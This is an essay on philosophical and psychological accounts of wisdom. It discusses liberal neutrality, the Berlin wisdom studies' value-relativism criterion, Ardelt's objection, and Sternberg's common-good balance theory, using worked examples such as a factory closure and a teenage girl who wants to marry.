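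The encyclopedia questions whether respecting people requires respecting their opinions. People can change their minds, so a state that favours a sound ideal and publicly gives its reasons might be respecting its citizens' ability to reason. Martha Nussbaum answers that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that a government that disparages those doctrines suggests their holders are worth less than other citizens. Her answer is persuasive about religion but much less so about a mild preference for television over opera, so the argument from respect seems to protect people's deepest commitments but not everything they like.

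Patten admits that his case for neutrality rests on a particular value, fair opportunity for self-determination. He sees nothing incoherent in this, since a country could stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway in order to remain friends with Sweden. Because neutrality rests on this value, the state owes no neutrality to people who would deny self-determination to others, and other important values can sometimes outweigh neutrality. *The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2009) takes a similar position. It gives up neutrality at the most abstract level but keeps it as a warning that governments do better not to decide some questions, such as which religion is true.

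### May the state promote good lives?

Perfectionists reject the general rule against promoting the good. Joseph Raz and George Sher are the best-known critics of neutrality among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz argued that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture", because valuable ways of life need political support. He thought there are many good ways to live, which one person cannot combine, and he did not want the state to impose a single ideal. But he also thought some ways of life are "worthless and demeaning" and that the state may discourage them. Sher argued that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a society stable or to prevent governments from abusing their power.

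Many of the policies perfectionists defend are mild. Franz Mang, in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, argues that a state may use taxes to support certain measures that promote good lives, and discusses the arts, drug abuse and public education. The coercion is indirect, since nobody has to attend the opera, and he denies that it disrespects anyone. Rawls's warning about oppression does not answer this argument well, because a state can fund an orchestra without the oppression it might need to make a whole country Catholic.

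Neutralists have a better reply, which appeals to fairness. Patten imagines a town that uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse ground but builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who dislike lacrosse are free to stay away, but they have less money left for what they do care about. The same complaint applies to subsidizing the opera, however good the singing is. The complaint does not show that such a subsidy is always wrong, and Patten himself allows that perfectionist reasons can sometimes outweigh neutrality.

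Some perfectionists accept a limited form of neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steven Wall's principle that the state should be neutral between ideals that reason cannot rank. Under this principle, the state would not favour a good life of teaching over a good life of farming, but it could favour either over a life of gambling if gambling really is worse. To apply the principle, someone has to decide which ideals reason can rank, and people disagree about that too.

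The most serious objection is that taking no side can itself be a grave wrong. Michael Sandel (1994), in his review of *Political Liberalism*, cites the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on whether slavery was wrong and to let each territory decide. Sandel asks how Rawls could oppose Douglas without relying on a contested moral view. Rawls can answer that slavery violates the idea of citizens as free and equal, which democracies share. This answer works today, but in 1858 many Americans did not apply that idea to enslaved people, and the dispute was partly about whether it applied to them.

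### From a state to a definition of wisdom

A procedural definition of wisdom resembles the thin theory, because both offer something people can use whatever their goals. But Rawls never relied on primary goods alone to make anyone behave justly. His choosers also do not know who they will be, which forces them to consider everyone's interests. The dishonest adviser knows that he is the adviser and not the widow. A definition of wisdom based on the thin theory alone leaves out the ignorance that made Rawls's self-interested choosers fair.

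The need for neutrality is also stronger for a state than for a definition of wisdom. A state taxes, fines and imprisons people, and most of them cannot easily leave, while readers who disagree with a definition can use another. Larmore's argument concerns principles that a state imposes, so it gives a psychologist little reason to keep compassion out of a definition of wisdom.

This changes if designers build the definition into an adviser that millions of people consult. Suppose the widow asks such a system whether to give most of her savings to her church, and its designers think that a wise person keeps her options open. It might gently encourage her, and everyone who asks a similar question, to wait. She can ignore the advice, so this is not coercion, but churches might receive noticeably less money without anyone having voted for that. Nussbaum's worry may apply here too, because people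 can feel that a widely trusted adviser looks down on their faith even if it has no power over them.

The debate among liberals therefore suggests three questions to ask of any definition of wisdom presented as neutral. The first is in which sense it is neutral. A definition may be written without any wish to favour a way of life, and justified without ranking ways of life, while its use still makes some of them harder to follow.

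It also matters which views neutrality covers. Rawls limited his overlapping consensus to reasonable doctrines, and Patten excluded views hostile to other people's self-determination. Agreement among the people present is not enough for neutrality, since a country where nearly everyone shares a religion is not neutral when it promotes that religion.

The remaining question is what the definition had to leave out to become neutral. Douglas's policy avoided a national verdict on slavery by not addressing whether slavery was wrong. Almost everyone would accept an instruction to "act well", but the village could not use it to decide whether to let its shops open on the Sabbath.

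## The Berlin wisdom studies and the criterion of value relativism, 1984–2004

A psychologist measuring wisdom needs a more specific standard than "act well" to judge whether one person's answer to a hard question is better than another's. From 1984, Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, including Jacqui Smith and Ursula Staudinger, developed a way to do this. They asked people what to do about difficult problems in other people's lives, and trained raters graded the answers. Part of the grade depended on whether the answer recognised that people's values and priorities differ, a criterion the researchers called value relativism.

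### Wisdom as expert knowledge

In *Wisdom*, their overview of the research, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expertise in "the fundamental pragmatics of life". They mean knowledge and judgment about the human condition and about how to plan, manage and understand a good life. Someone with this expertise knows, for example, that people want different things at twenty and at sixty, and that most people leave something unfinished when they die.

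The Berlin group borrowed the idea of expertise from studies of fields such as chess and physics. Chess players mostly agree about what counts as a good move, but there is often no such agreement about how to live well. The group accepted that knowledge about life is open-ended and poorly defined, but assumed that some answers are better than others and that trained raters could recognise the better ones.

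Raters judge each answer on five criteria. Two of them, factual and procedural knowledge, apply to any kind of expertise. Factual knowledge here covers what people are like, how relationships and lives tend to develop, and what the social norms are. Procedural knowledge includes how to give advice, how to weigh one goal against another, and what to do if a plan fails.

The researchers consider the other three criteria specific to wisdom. Life-span contextualism means seeing a problem in the context of the person's past and future, family, work, culture and period of history. Value relativism means acknowledging and tolerating differences in values. Recognition and management of uncertainty means seeing that one knows only part of the situation and cannot foresee the future, and having ways to cope with that.

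Procedural knowledge is something a person has learned, like a plumber's knowledge of how to stop a leak. A procedural conception of wisdom, despite the similar name, concerns how a person reasons, whatever she has learned. A thoughtful nineteen-year-old may listen to everyone, admit her ignorance and look for a compromise, and still have no idea how to talk to a friend who wants to die. She would do well on a procedural conception but lose points in the Berlin studies for lacking procedural knowledge. Later scales of wise reasoning mostly leave out this kind of knowledge.

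### How an answer becomes a score

Participants first practised thinking aloud. The researchers then gave them a problem about an invented person. In one problem, the person gets a phone call from a good friend who says that he cannot go on and has decided to kill himself. In another, the person looks back on her life and realises that she has not achieved what she once planned. Participants said what they thought the person should consider and do, and the researchers recorded and transcribed their answers. Raters trained with a manual then scored each transcript on a seven-point scale for each criterion.

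The scores were fairly stable. When adults retook the test over twelve months, their two sets of scores correlated at between .65 and .94, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Baltes and Staudinger also report that many people can learn to rate answers in close agreement with each other. This shows that raters can apply the manual consistently, but not that the manual describes wisdom, since raters trained to give points for politeness would also agree.

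The best-known problem concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Baltes and Staudinger print shortened versions of two answers. The low-scoring speaker says that marrying at that age "would be utterly wrong" and that supporting such a crazy idea would be irresponsible. The high-scoring speaker agrees that marriage is not usually good for girls of 15 but thinks of exceptions. The girl might be terminally ill, or have just lost her parents, or live in another culture or period. The speaker also considers her emotional state and how to talk with her, but does not say in the printed excerpt whether she should marry.

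The low-scoring answer is poor in almost every respect. The speaker offers no facts about early marriage, has no plan, and shows no curiosity about the girl. Comparing this answer with the high-scoring one therefore shows little about what value relativism contributes to the score. Comparing two invented answers that are equally well informed can isolate that contribution.

Suppose Ruth, a family court social worker, and Daniel, a teacher, hear about the girl. They know that girls who marry at 15 often leave school and come to depend on their husbands' money. Both would talk to her alone, find out whether she is pregnant or under pressure, and bring in an aunt she trusts. They consider what she may want at 25 and admit that they could be wrong about her reasons. Ruth has also thought about what to do if the girl runs away.

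The girl's parents believe that early marriage protects a daughter's honour. Ruth knows this, and knows that the girl's grandmothers married at the same age. She says that the parents are wrong and that no adult should help to marry off a child. Daniel would also try to prevent the wedding. But he says that honour is a serious matter to this family, that his own respect for schooling and independence comes from his upbringing, and that he would look for something everyone could accept, such as a long engagement. A rater might score them like this:

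| Criterion | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 6 | 6 |
| Procedural knowledge | 7 | 6 |
| Life-span contextualism | 6 | 6 |
| Value relativism | 2 | 7 |
| Uncertainty | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Without value relativism, Ruth would average 6.25 and Daniel 6.0, so this one criterion reverses their order. It also keeps Ruth's answer from counting as wise. Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each, and Ruth scored 2 on value relativism, even though her average is above 5.

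Real answers are probably seldom as uneven as Ruth's. In the Berlin studies the criteria correlated with each other at about .50 to .77, so people who did well on one tended to do well on the rest. But correlations of that size allow for someone like Ruth, who knows a great deal and will not compromise on a moral question.

### What value relativism requires

The definition of value relativism combines acknowledging differences in values with tolerating them. Ruth acknowledges the difference, since she can explain what the parents believe and why, but she refuses to tolerate what they want to do. If raters gave points for acknowledgment alone, she might get a 6, and her average would then equal Daniel's. Almost anyone could accept that wisdom includes recognizing the fact that values differ, but tolerance is a moral attitude, and people disagree about how far it should go.

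Baltes and Staudinger limit the relativism in their criterion. They write that wisdom "is not meant to imply full-blown relativity of values" and that it includes a concern with virtue and the common good, and they make an exception for "certain universal values". Advising the 15-year-old girl in their test problem to marry right away just because some culture approves would therefore misapply the criterion.

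But the overview does not list the universal values and instead refers readers to a book by Kekes. A rater therefore has to decide whether protecting children from marriage is one of them. If it is, Ruth should not lose points for upholding it. If it isn't, she was treating her own priorities as everyone's. Two raters who disagree about child marriage could give her very different scores. A manual could settle the matter, but then whoever wrote it would have made the moral judgment.

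Rawls faced a similar difficulty when he limited his consensus to reasonable doctrines, but he asked for less. A reasonable citizen has to accept that careful, honest people reach different conclusions about how to live. Ruth could accept this about many things, perhaps even marriage, and still insist that the wedding must not happen. Daniel goes further by treating his own values as a product of his upbringing.

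In his unfinished book *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue*, Baltes (2004) contrasts religious and secular ideas of wisdom. Religious writers usually tie wisdom to a particular set of values, while secular writers treat recognizing that values vary as part of wisdom. In a section heading, he writes that religion helps to specify what wisdom is but probably makes the result less valid across cultures. This is a sensible reason for a psychologist to prefer the secular idea, since a test based on one faith would be of little use for studying people of another.

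The preference still affects who scores well. If the problem is about a couple who want to divorce, a devout Catholic who says that marriage is for life would probably lose points, while an atheist who says that it depends on what the couple believe would gain some. In Patten's terms, the criterion is not neutral in effect, though it may be neutral in aim, since the researchers may not have meant to favour anyone.

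Some evidence suggests that the other criteria are not simply Western. Baltes and Staudinger cite a 1999 study by Peng and Nisbett, in which Chinese students liked proverbs containing contradictions more than American students did, and regard this preference as consistent with their conception of wisdom. But liking contradictory proverbs doesn't imply tolerating other people's morals, so the study offers little support for value relativism in particular.

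### Is the Berlin scale substantive?

The Berlin researchers' general idea of wisdom is clearly substantive. Baltes and Staudinger describe wisdom as knowledge that a person uses for her own good and that of others, and as a combination of knowledge and virtue. They find the same idea in everyday speech, where calling someone wise usually implies that she means well. They also see much similarity between their theory and Sternberg's, which defines wisdom by the common good.

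None of the five criteria, however, covers the speaker's aims. The researchers had assumed that concern for other people's well-being went along with practically all the criteria. By 2000 they worried that readers might think they had ignored it, and wrote that "nothing could be further from our intentions". They were considering a sixth criterion, which would have stated explicitly that wisdom is for the benefit of oneself and others.

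The dishonest adviser shows why the missing criterion matters. He does not know the girl who wants to marry and would gain nothing by giving her bad advice, so he could sincerely say everything he knows about lonely people, family pressure and the uncertainty of the future. He easily tolerates other people's values because he has never cared what his clients believe. He might score above 5 on every criterion while continuing to steal from the widow.

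Even the sixth criterion might not rule him out, because raters have only a transcript and he could recommend whatever is best for the girl, her parents and her future children. This would show that he knows what would be good for them, but not that he would do it if he stood to lose by it.

The Berlin scores therefore measure something close to what Whitcomb calls practical wisdom, which is knowing how to live well, whether or not one tries to. This places the scale between the procedural and substantive conceptions. To score well, an answer must show tolerance and a lot of knowledge, but the speaker does not need good aims. Tolerance is a moral demand, though an odd one to make on its own, because it lowers the score of Ruth, who wants to protect a child, but not that of a man who robs old women.

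The researchers could reply that such a man must be rare. In 2003 Ute Kunzmann and Baltes found that people with higher scores cared more about their friends' well-being, society and the environment, and less about living pleasurably. If that holds generally, the scores are a reasonable guide to people's aims on average, but the widow needs to know the aims of one particular man.

### Who scored well

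High scores were rare, even among people who deal with such problems for a living. In two studies the Berlin group tested clinical psychologists, who scored higher than people of similar age and education in other professions but averaged only 3.8. Baltes and Staudinger call this slightly above the mean of the scale, but if the scale runs from 1 to 7, its midpoint is 4 and 3.8 is slightly below it. An answer had to score above 5 to count as wise, so the psychologists' average was well short of that.

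Clinical psychologists may have scored higher because thoughtful people are more likely to enter the profession. To test this, the researchers compared the effect of profession with the effects of intelligence and personality. Profession made the largest separate contribution, accounting for 15% of the variation in scores. This suggests that training and practice help, but because people chose their own careers, the comparison cannot rule out every other difference between them.

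In four studies with a total of 533 people aged 20 to 89, average scores neither rose nor fell between about 25 and 75. Scores may decline after that, when memory and other mental abilities weaken more broadly. A study of adolescents suggested that people gain most of this knowledge between about 15 and 25.

These studies compared people of different ages instead of following the same people for decades, so differences between generations could have hidden a real change. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, more recent research also found that wisdom does not uniformly increase with age. There was some evidence that older people with the right kinds of experience were more common than younger people among the top 20% of scorers. Baltes and Staudinger predicted that the "world record" in wisdom might belong to someone in their sixties.

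Because psychologists had devised the Berlin wisdom test, it might have favoured other psychologists. In *People nominated as wise* (1995), Baltes, Staudinger and two colleagues looked for this bias. A panel of non-psychologists considered 156 public figures and chose 21 whom they regarded as wise, without using the Berlin definition. None of the 21 was a psychologist. They were aged 41 to 79, with an average age of 64.

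The researchers gave these nominees a problem about planning a life and the problem about the suicidal friend. They gave the same problems to clinical psychologists of similar age and to two groups of highly educated adults, one young and one old. Overall, the nominees did at least as well as the psychologists, and on the suicide problem they did better than every other group.

This is some of the best evidence for the scale, because the panel chose the nominees independently of it. The evidence is limited because there were few nominees and all of them were prominent. People may become prominent partly because they speak well about difficult subjects, which the test also requires.

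Other results suggest that the scores reflect more than intelligence. One study compared wisdom scores with 33 measures of intelligence, personality, creativity and thinking style. Ten of these together predicted 40% of the variation in scores, but no single measure predicted more than 18%. Intelligence and personality each added only about 2% beyond what the other measures predicted.

The two thinking styles most closely linked to high wisdom scores were a liking for evaluating and comparing things, and a liking for going beyond existing rules and tolerating ambiguity. People who enjoy going beyond rules may be wiser, or they may just find it easier to earn points for value relativism and uncertainty. The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations because the wisdom scores include those points.

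In a further experiment, some participants discussed the problem with a person close to them and then had time to reflect before answering alone. Others imagined a conversation with someone of their choice. Both groups improved by nearly one standard deviation, enough to move an average person above roughly five-sixths of the others. Baltes's group took this as support for the view that wisdom belongs mainly to a culture, and that individuals on their own are only "weak" carriers of it.

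### Ardelt's objection and the Berlin reply

In *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System* (2004), Monika Ardelt argued that the Berlin group had measured what people know about life and called it wisdom. She thought that wisdom exists only in wise people, and that a great book of advice contains theoretical knowledge, which becomes wisdom only when a reader takes it in and lives by it. The Berlin researchers, by contrast, thought raters could apply their criteria to a constitution or a religious text as well as to a person.

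A marriage counsellor might give an excellent answer about the 15-year-old but shout at his own wife. On the Berlin view his answer is still wise, but Ardelt would not call him wise, because his knowledge has not changed how he lives. Many philosophers would have some sympathy with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that someone who has only learned from others how to live well lacks the understanding needed for wisdom and could not give good advice.

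In Ardelt's own model, wisdom has three dimensions, and a wise person needs all of them. The cognitive dimension is insight into oneself and other people, including the limits of what anyone can know. The reflective dimension is the ability to see events from several perspectives, and the affective dimension is sympathy and compassion. Refusing to tolerate the wedding does not make Ruth less wise on this model, provided that she has tried to see it as the parents do and feels sympathy for everyone involved. The dishonest adviser does not qualify as wise, because he lacks compassion.

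Baltes and Kunzmann (2004), in *The Two Faces of Wisdom*, replied that there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom. One, which they associate with Western philosophy, is to analyse wisdom as an ideal body of knowledge and judgment. Another, closer to Asian traditions, is to look for wisdom in wise people and what they produce. They preferred to start with the ideal, because wise persons "are approximations to wisdom, but they are not wisdom." They also rejected Ardelt's suggestion that they had reduced wisdom to "cold" cognition, citing the emotional, motivational and social factors their research had linked to wisdom.

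The links are real, but they answer only part of her objection. Even if people who score well also tend to care about others, the score itself still depends on what a person says about a stranger's problem. Baltes and Staudinger had already conceded in 2000 that, apart from the nominees and some correlations, they had no evidence connecting this knowledge with behaviour. They did not know whether people who did well on the test managed their own lives any better.

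Baltes's stronger argument against starting with wise persons is that people rarely agree on who they are. In his unfinished book, he describes what happens when a group tries to name some. Someone suggests King Solomon, and someone else remembers how ruthlessly he gained and kept power. Someone suggests Confucius, and others object that he could be harsh with people. The group needs some idea of what wisdom is before it can choose between candidates, and Aristotle's good man raises the same difficulty. But the objections to Solomon and Confucius are moral, so they fit Ardelt's view better than a test that leaves out how people behave.

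Ardelt's questionnaire also has a weakness, because it asks people to describe themselves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that critics doubt such methods because people may give answers that make them look good. The dishonest adviser would have to lie to score well on the questionnaire, but he already lies routinely in his work. The Berlin interview would be harder to fake, but he would not need to fake it, since he knows what to say about the girl.

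## Sternberg's definition of wisdom by the common good, 1998–2026

In 1998, the American psychologist Robert Sternberg published the balance theory, which defines wisdom by the aim of benefiting oneself and others. Under this theory, the dishonest adviser may be highly intelligent but is not wise. Two years later, the Berlin researchers wrote that they were considering a criterion about the same aim.

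*The Balance Theory of Wisdom* (evidencebasedwisdom, 2015) quotes Sternberg's definition of wisdom as the application of tacit knowledge, "as mediated by values", toward a common good. Tacit knowledge is what people learn from experience without formal teaching, and they may not be able to put it into words. A wise person reaches the common good by balancing her own interests (intrapersonal), other people's (interpersonal) and larger ones (extrapersonal), such as those of a town or the environment. She also balances adapting to her surroundings, shaping them and selecting new ones.

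Sternberg has reworded the definition several times. *Why Schools Should Teach for Wisdom* (2001) included explicit knowledge and a balance between the short and the long term. Later versions mention intelligence and creativity. By around 2017, when evidencebasedwisdom interviewed him for its *Wisdom Profiles*, "values" had become "positive ethical values". This last change matters most here because everyone has values of some kind, including a man who thinks careless old people deserve to lose their money.

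### A factory closure, part by part

Suppose Joan owns a tile factory with 180 workers in a small town, and it has lost money for three years. Her accountant can tell her how much, but only experience has taught her that the kiln foreman will admit how bad the old kilns are if she asks him alone, and that the lorry drivers will spread any plan around town before she can announce it. Her values affect how she uses this tacit knowledge. For example, she believes she owes something to the workers who took a pay cut in the last recession to keep the factory open.

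Joan has her own interests, since she would like to retire with some money and her father's name is over the gate. The other people involved include the workers, who have mortgages, and her brother, who holds a third of the shares and wants to sell. The larger interests include the town's shops and school, and the river, because waste from the glazes runs into it.

Keeping everyone employed would get 180 families through the winter in the short term, but in the long term each year's losses would use up money that could have gone to the workers when the factory closed.

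She could adapt by cutting a shift and hoping orders recover. She could shape her surroundings by buying one electric kiln and making tiles for the restoration of old buildings, which few competitors do. Or she could select a new environment by closing the factory and helping people find work at a dairy twenty miles away. Sternberg, Reznitskaya and Jarvin (2007), in *Teaching for wisdom*, write that people typically look for a balance between adapting and shaping, and may leave a job, a community or a marriage when they cannot make it fit.

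After a month Joan has two serious plans. She can close the factory now and give all 180 workers a year's pay. Or she can keep 60 of them on the restoration tiles and give the other 120 workers four months' pay each, because the new kiln will take the rest of the money. Under the second plan, the factory would also keep putting some waste into the river.

She has now considered everything the definition mentions, but she still has to choose. Balancing does not mean giving every interest equal weight. According to Robert J. Sternberg's *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, a page on his own website, the weights depend on how far each option contributes to the common good. Suppose Joan marks each plan out of 5 for how well it serves the people affected:

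| Whose interests | Close now | Keep 60 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Joan and her brother | 4 | 2 |
| The workers | 3 | 5 |
| The town | 1 | 4 |
| People who use the river | 5 | 1 |
| Total, all weighted equally | 13 | 12 |
| Total, workers counted twice | 16 | 17 |

She should close the factory if everyone counts equally, but keep part of it open if the workers count twice. To choose the weights, she needs to know which plan does more for the common good, but she was weighing the interests to find that out.

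This would be a serious fault in a formula for making decisions, but Sternberg doesn't claim to have one. He counts finding the common good, and persuading other people that it suits them, as a large part of wisdom. On this reading, the theory describes a wise person's aim, much as "find the cause of the illness" describes a doctor's, although a doctor more often finds out later whether she was right.

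Sternberg sometimes suggests a practical way around the problem. He and his frequent co-author, the psychologist Judith Glück, discuss Paul, a teacher with three children, whose mother is 78, ill and afraid of dying alone. She wants to move in with his family and refuses to consider assisted living. Sternberg and Glück propose that she live with them for six months, or that Paul find her a home nearby for the same period, after which they can all reconsider. This is sensible advice, and the family need not agree beforehand on how to weigh the mother's fear against everyone else's peace. Joan cannot close the factory for a six-month trial, because the best workers would take other jobs and the customers would find another supplier.

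### Why the end is in the definition

Sternberg often supports his definition with examples of educated people who did terrible things. In *It's Not What You Know, but How You Use It* (2002), he points out that Radovan Karadzic, then wanted for war crimes in Bosnia, had trained as a psychiatrist, and that many leading Nazis had doctorates. He concludes that traditional education offers "little protection against evil-doing". Sternberg and Glück, in *The Psychology of Wisdom*, add that many educated Nazis used their knowledge to construct a false theory of racial superiority.

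Sternberg and colleagues cite the finding that IQ scores had risen by about nine points per generation in more than a dozen countries, without making societies obviously happier or more peaceful. Sternberg therefore wants schools to teach something besides intelligence. The finding suggests that intelligence is not enough, but it cannot show that wisdom is what is missing, because weapons, governments and economies also changed over those generations.

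All of this is a stronger objection to judging people by intelligence or education alone than to a procedural definition of wisdom, which already requires more than intelligence. Few people would credit Hitler with intellectual humility or an interest in other people's points of view, so a psychologist who scored only his reasoning would probably not call him wise either.

Sternberg's account of foolishness shows how much a procedural definition can exclude. He lists six errors that clever people make and illustrates them with Enron, the American energy company whose executives hid its losses in shell companies. The executives were unrealistically optimistic and thought they knew everything, could do whatever they wanted, and could not be caught. These four errors are faults of judgment, which humility and a habit of checking would help to correct. The other two are egocentrism, or considering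 only how a decision benefits oneself, and ethical disengagement, or treating ethics as something for other people.

The dishonest adviser commits only the last two. He isn't optimistic, he knows how little he knows, and he takes precautions because he thinks someone might catch him. Only the requirement about the common good excludes him, so he is a better argument for Sternberg's definition than Hitler or the Enron executives are.

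One could still question using "wisdom" for this combination, since we could call the adviser a wise reasoner and a bad man without losing any information about him. Sternberg prefers one word partly because he wants schools and voters to look for good judgment and good aims together, and "wise" would be less useful for that if it also applied to swindlers. This is a good reason to choose a definition, but it doesn't show that good judgment and good aims are one psychological trait.

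### Who counts in the common good

Sternberg and Glück describe a common good "that reaches out to all", beyond a person's family, friends and associates. In *The Psychology of Wisdom*, they connect this with how closely countries now depend on each other, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This suggests that everyone a decision affects should count.

If Joan closes her factory, a competitor abroad may take her orders and hire fifty workers who are much poorer than hers. Their gain seems to be part of a common good that includes everyone. But if Joan told her own workers that she was closing partly to benefit strangers overseas, most of them would think she had forgotten what she owed them. Sternberg's definition allows both views, because it lists others' interests and larger interests without saying whether people who are close to her, or who have worked for her for years, have a stronger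 claim.

Sternberg and colleagues write that wisdom is not involved when someone tries to maximise certain people's interests and minimise other people's, though they accept that a common good may be better for some than for others. This rules out slavery, which their school lessons use as an example of a choice that made economic sense to European settlers and caused enormous suffering. The implication for the union representative at Joan's factory is less clear. Her job is to get as much as possible for the workers, and she may not care what happens to Joan's retirement. Perhaps a town does better if somebody argues for the workers and somebody else for the river. If so, she can serve the common good without aiming at it, but she may not count as wise under Sternberg's definition, which depends on what a person seeks.

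### Who decides when people disagree

Two people can also agree about whose interests count but disagree about what is good for those people. Sternberg and Glück mention parents who think they know better than their teenage children. In their view, wise parents may know better, but they take the child's perspective very seriously and look for a solution that balances the child's needs with their own beliefs.

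An honest adviser could treat the widow's gift to her church this way by suggesting that she give a third now and decide about the rest next year. But if she believes that God is asking her to give up her security, a careful compromise misses the point of the gift. The adviser has balanced her wish against his idea of her welfare, and she may reasonably ask why his idea should matter.

Sternberg and Glück accept that judging something as positive or negative is partly "in the eye of the beholder". They reply that people who study wisdom generally believe in a common good that goes beyond personal opinion and ideology. Their examples of principles that do this are the golden rule (treat others as you would want them to treat you) and the rule of harming others as little as possible.

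Like honesty, both rules exclude the dishonest adviser, but neither settles what Joan should do. If she were a worker, she might prefer to leave with a year's pay, while a 58-year-old kiln hand might prefer any job in the town where he has always lived. Treating him as she would want to be treated could mean giving him what she would choose, or asking him what he wants, as she would want to be asked. The second reading is surely better, but 180 people will give her different answers. The rule about harm doesn't help much either, since one plan harms the town and the other the river.

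The phrase "positive ethical values" has the same problem. Sternberg and Glück recognise that terrorists may sincerely believe they are acting ethically, so a sense of right and wrong is not enough. They explain that positive values help to achieve a good for other individuals and groups as well as one's own. This excludes the terrorist, but people who disagree about what is good for those other groups will also disagree about which values are positive.

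Sternberg's remaining answer is persuasion, since he counts winning others over to a common good as part of wisdom. This is attractive because it gives the other people a say, but their agreement is weak evidence, since a persuasive owner might talk the whole town into a bad plan and a wise one might fail to convince anybody. The chapter title "Why People Often Prefer Wise Guys to Guys Who Are Wise" (Sternberg and Glück, 2019) acknowledges that people often reject wise advice.

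### Teaching an end without teaching values

Sternberg and his colleagues faced this difficulty in practice when they designed history lessons for American middle schools. They wanted pupils to become wiser, which on their definition means pursuing a common good, but they did not want to tell pupils what to value. They write that teachers should not "force-feed a set of values" but should encourage pupils to develop "their own prosocial ones", meaning values that benefit other people.

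Many of the exercises train reasoning. In one, pupils read how a colonial newspaper, a British captain and a Boston shoemaker each described the Boston Massacre of 1770, when British soldiers fired on a crowd. The pupils discuss why the accounts differ and how far to trust each, then write their own and consider how their point of view affected it. In another, they read arguments for and against American independence, study a compromise that the politician Joseph Galloway proposed, and suggest compromises of their own.

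The lessons on values are also quite open. Pupils read Benjamin Franklin's plan for making himself morally perfect, choose three values that matter to them, and record for a week how well they live up to them. But the same programme makes the common good "the guiding principle in choosing between different possible solutions". A pupil who thinks hard about Franklin and decides that he values winning, money and his own family has developed his own values, but they are not prosocial. The designers chose this limit on pupils' freedom, and most parents would probably agree with it.

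The psychologist Diane Halpern agreed with Sternberg in *Why Wisdom?* (2001) that children can learn to think from several perspectives, but she defined wisdom more loosely, as "critical thinking within a system of values." Her definition does not specify which values, so it avoids having to define the common good, but it also does not exclude a critical thinker who starts from cruel values.

### Glück and Weststrate's elephant

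Glück later tried to explain how concern for others works together with good reasoning. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, argue that wisdom researchers are like the blind men in an old Indian story, who each touch a different part of an elephant and describe it very differently. Their model combines six components, three of them cognitive (knowledge about life, metacognition and self-reflection). The others are an exploratory orientation (roughly, openness and a wish to understand), concern for others, and the ability to regulate one's emotions.

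They propose that people need the second three to use the first three when life is difficult. Joan may know a great deal about layoffs and reason very fairly about someone else's factory. But when her own workers are shouting at her in a meeting, she will use little of this unless she stays calm, wants to understand why they are so angry, and cares what happens to them. This would explain why people who reason wisely in a laboratory do not always act wisely at home.

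Scores on different wisdom tests seldom correlate above .30, which suggests that the tests measure different things. Glück's group gave people four such tests and interviewed them about a serious conflict and another difficult event in their lives. Raters scored the interviews using criteria from four theories of wisdom, and these scores correlated at .70 to .80. For example, the Berlin test and Ardelt's questionnaire correlated at only .25, but interview ratings based on the two theories' criteria correlated at .72. Students who rated the interviews by their own ideas of wisdom largely agreed with the other raters, with correlations above .60.

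Glück and Weststrate take this to mean that the theories describe parts of one thing and that most of the differences come from the tests. That may be right, but all the raters were judging the same stories. If a story makes someone seem admirable, raters may rate her highly for perspective, compassion and knowledge. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these qualities go together in the stories people tell about themselves than that they go together in the people.

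Glück and Weststrate's model also defines wise behaviour partly in moral terms, since it includes applying ethical principles and searching for solutions that maximise a common good. Their claim that wise behaviour requires concern for others is therefore partly true by definition. A psychologist could separately test whether such concern also makes people better at understanding a conflict, without deciding what the common good is. She could check, for instance, whether caring owners predict their workers' reactions more accurately than indifferent ones do.

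Glück and Weststrate decide what belongs in the model partly by looking at what non-experts mean by wisdom. In three studies, people described times when they or someone else had acted wisely, and many of the stories involved helping others or a larger group. This supports Sternberg's claim that ordinary people connect wisdom with good ends. But the same research suggests that people call their own behaviour wise only if things turned out well. Glück and Weststrate reject this usage, arguing that wise behaviour remains wise if it fails, just as aggressive behaviour is still aggressive if it hurts nobody. Their reasoning is persuasive, and it means that ordinary usage alone cannot settle the dispute about good ends.

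### The symposium of 2026

In 2026 Sternberg, Glück and Michel Ferrari presented their views in a symposium in the *Review of General Psychology*, which had published the balance theory in 1998. All three connect wisdom with values, but in different ways.

Sternberg had by then proposed a "tree of philosophy" theory, which derives the requirements of wisdom from the branches of philosophy. It takes from epistemology, the study of knowledge, the requirement that a wise person know what she does and does not know. The theory also lists moral requirements explicitly, whereas the 1998 definition referred only to values and a common good. Glück described six qualities of wise people, including an orientation toward the greater good. Ferrari holds that calling something wise marks it as worthy of admiration, which implies that no description of a person's reasoning or motives is enough on its own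 to establish that the person is wise.

Suppose Joan closes the factory, and her foreman and her brother argue about whether this was wise. On Sternberg's view, they should ask whether the decision meets the requirements, including the moral ones. On Glück's view, they should ask instead whether Joan herself cared about the greater good and had the other five qualities. If Ferrari is right, they could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the decision was wise, because the foreman does not admire what she did.

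Glück's approach is probably the easiest for psychologists to use, because they may be able to measure how much Joan cares about the town without deciding whether she should have closed the factory. The approach is still not value-neutral. Someone has to decide that caring about the greater good is part of wisdom while, say, loyalty to one's own family is not, and Ferrari's point applies to that decision too.

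Sincere fanatics are also a problem for a measure of motives. A man who plants a bomb because he believes it will benefit humanity may care about the greater good more than Joan does. Sternberg can exclude him by saying that the bomber's values are not positive. Glück would have to rely more on the other qualities, such as self-reflection and openness, and argue that someone who really had them would have doubted his cause before building the bomb.

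## Measuring wise reasoning in particular situations since 2010

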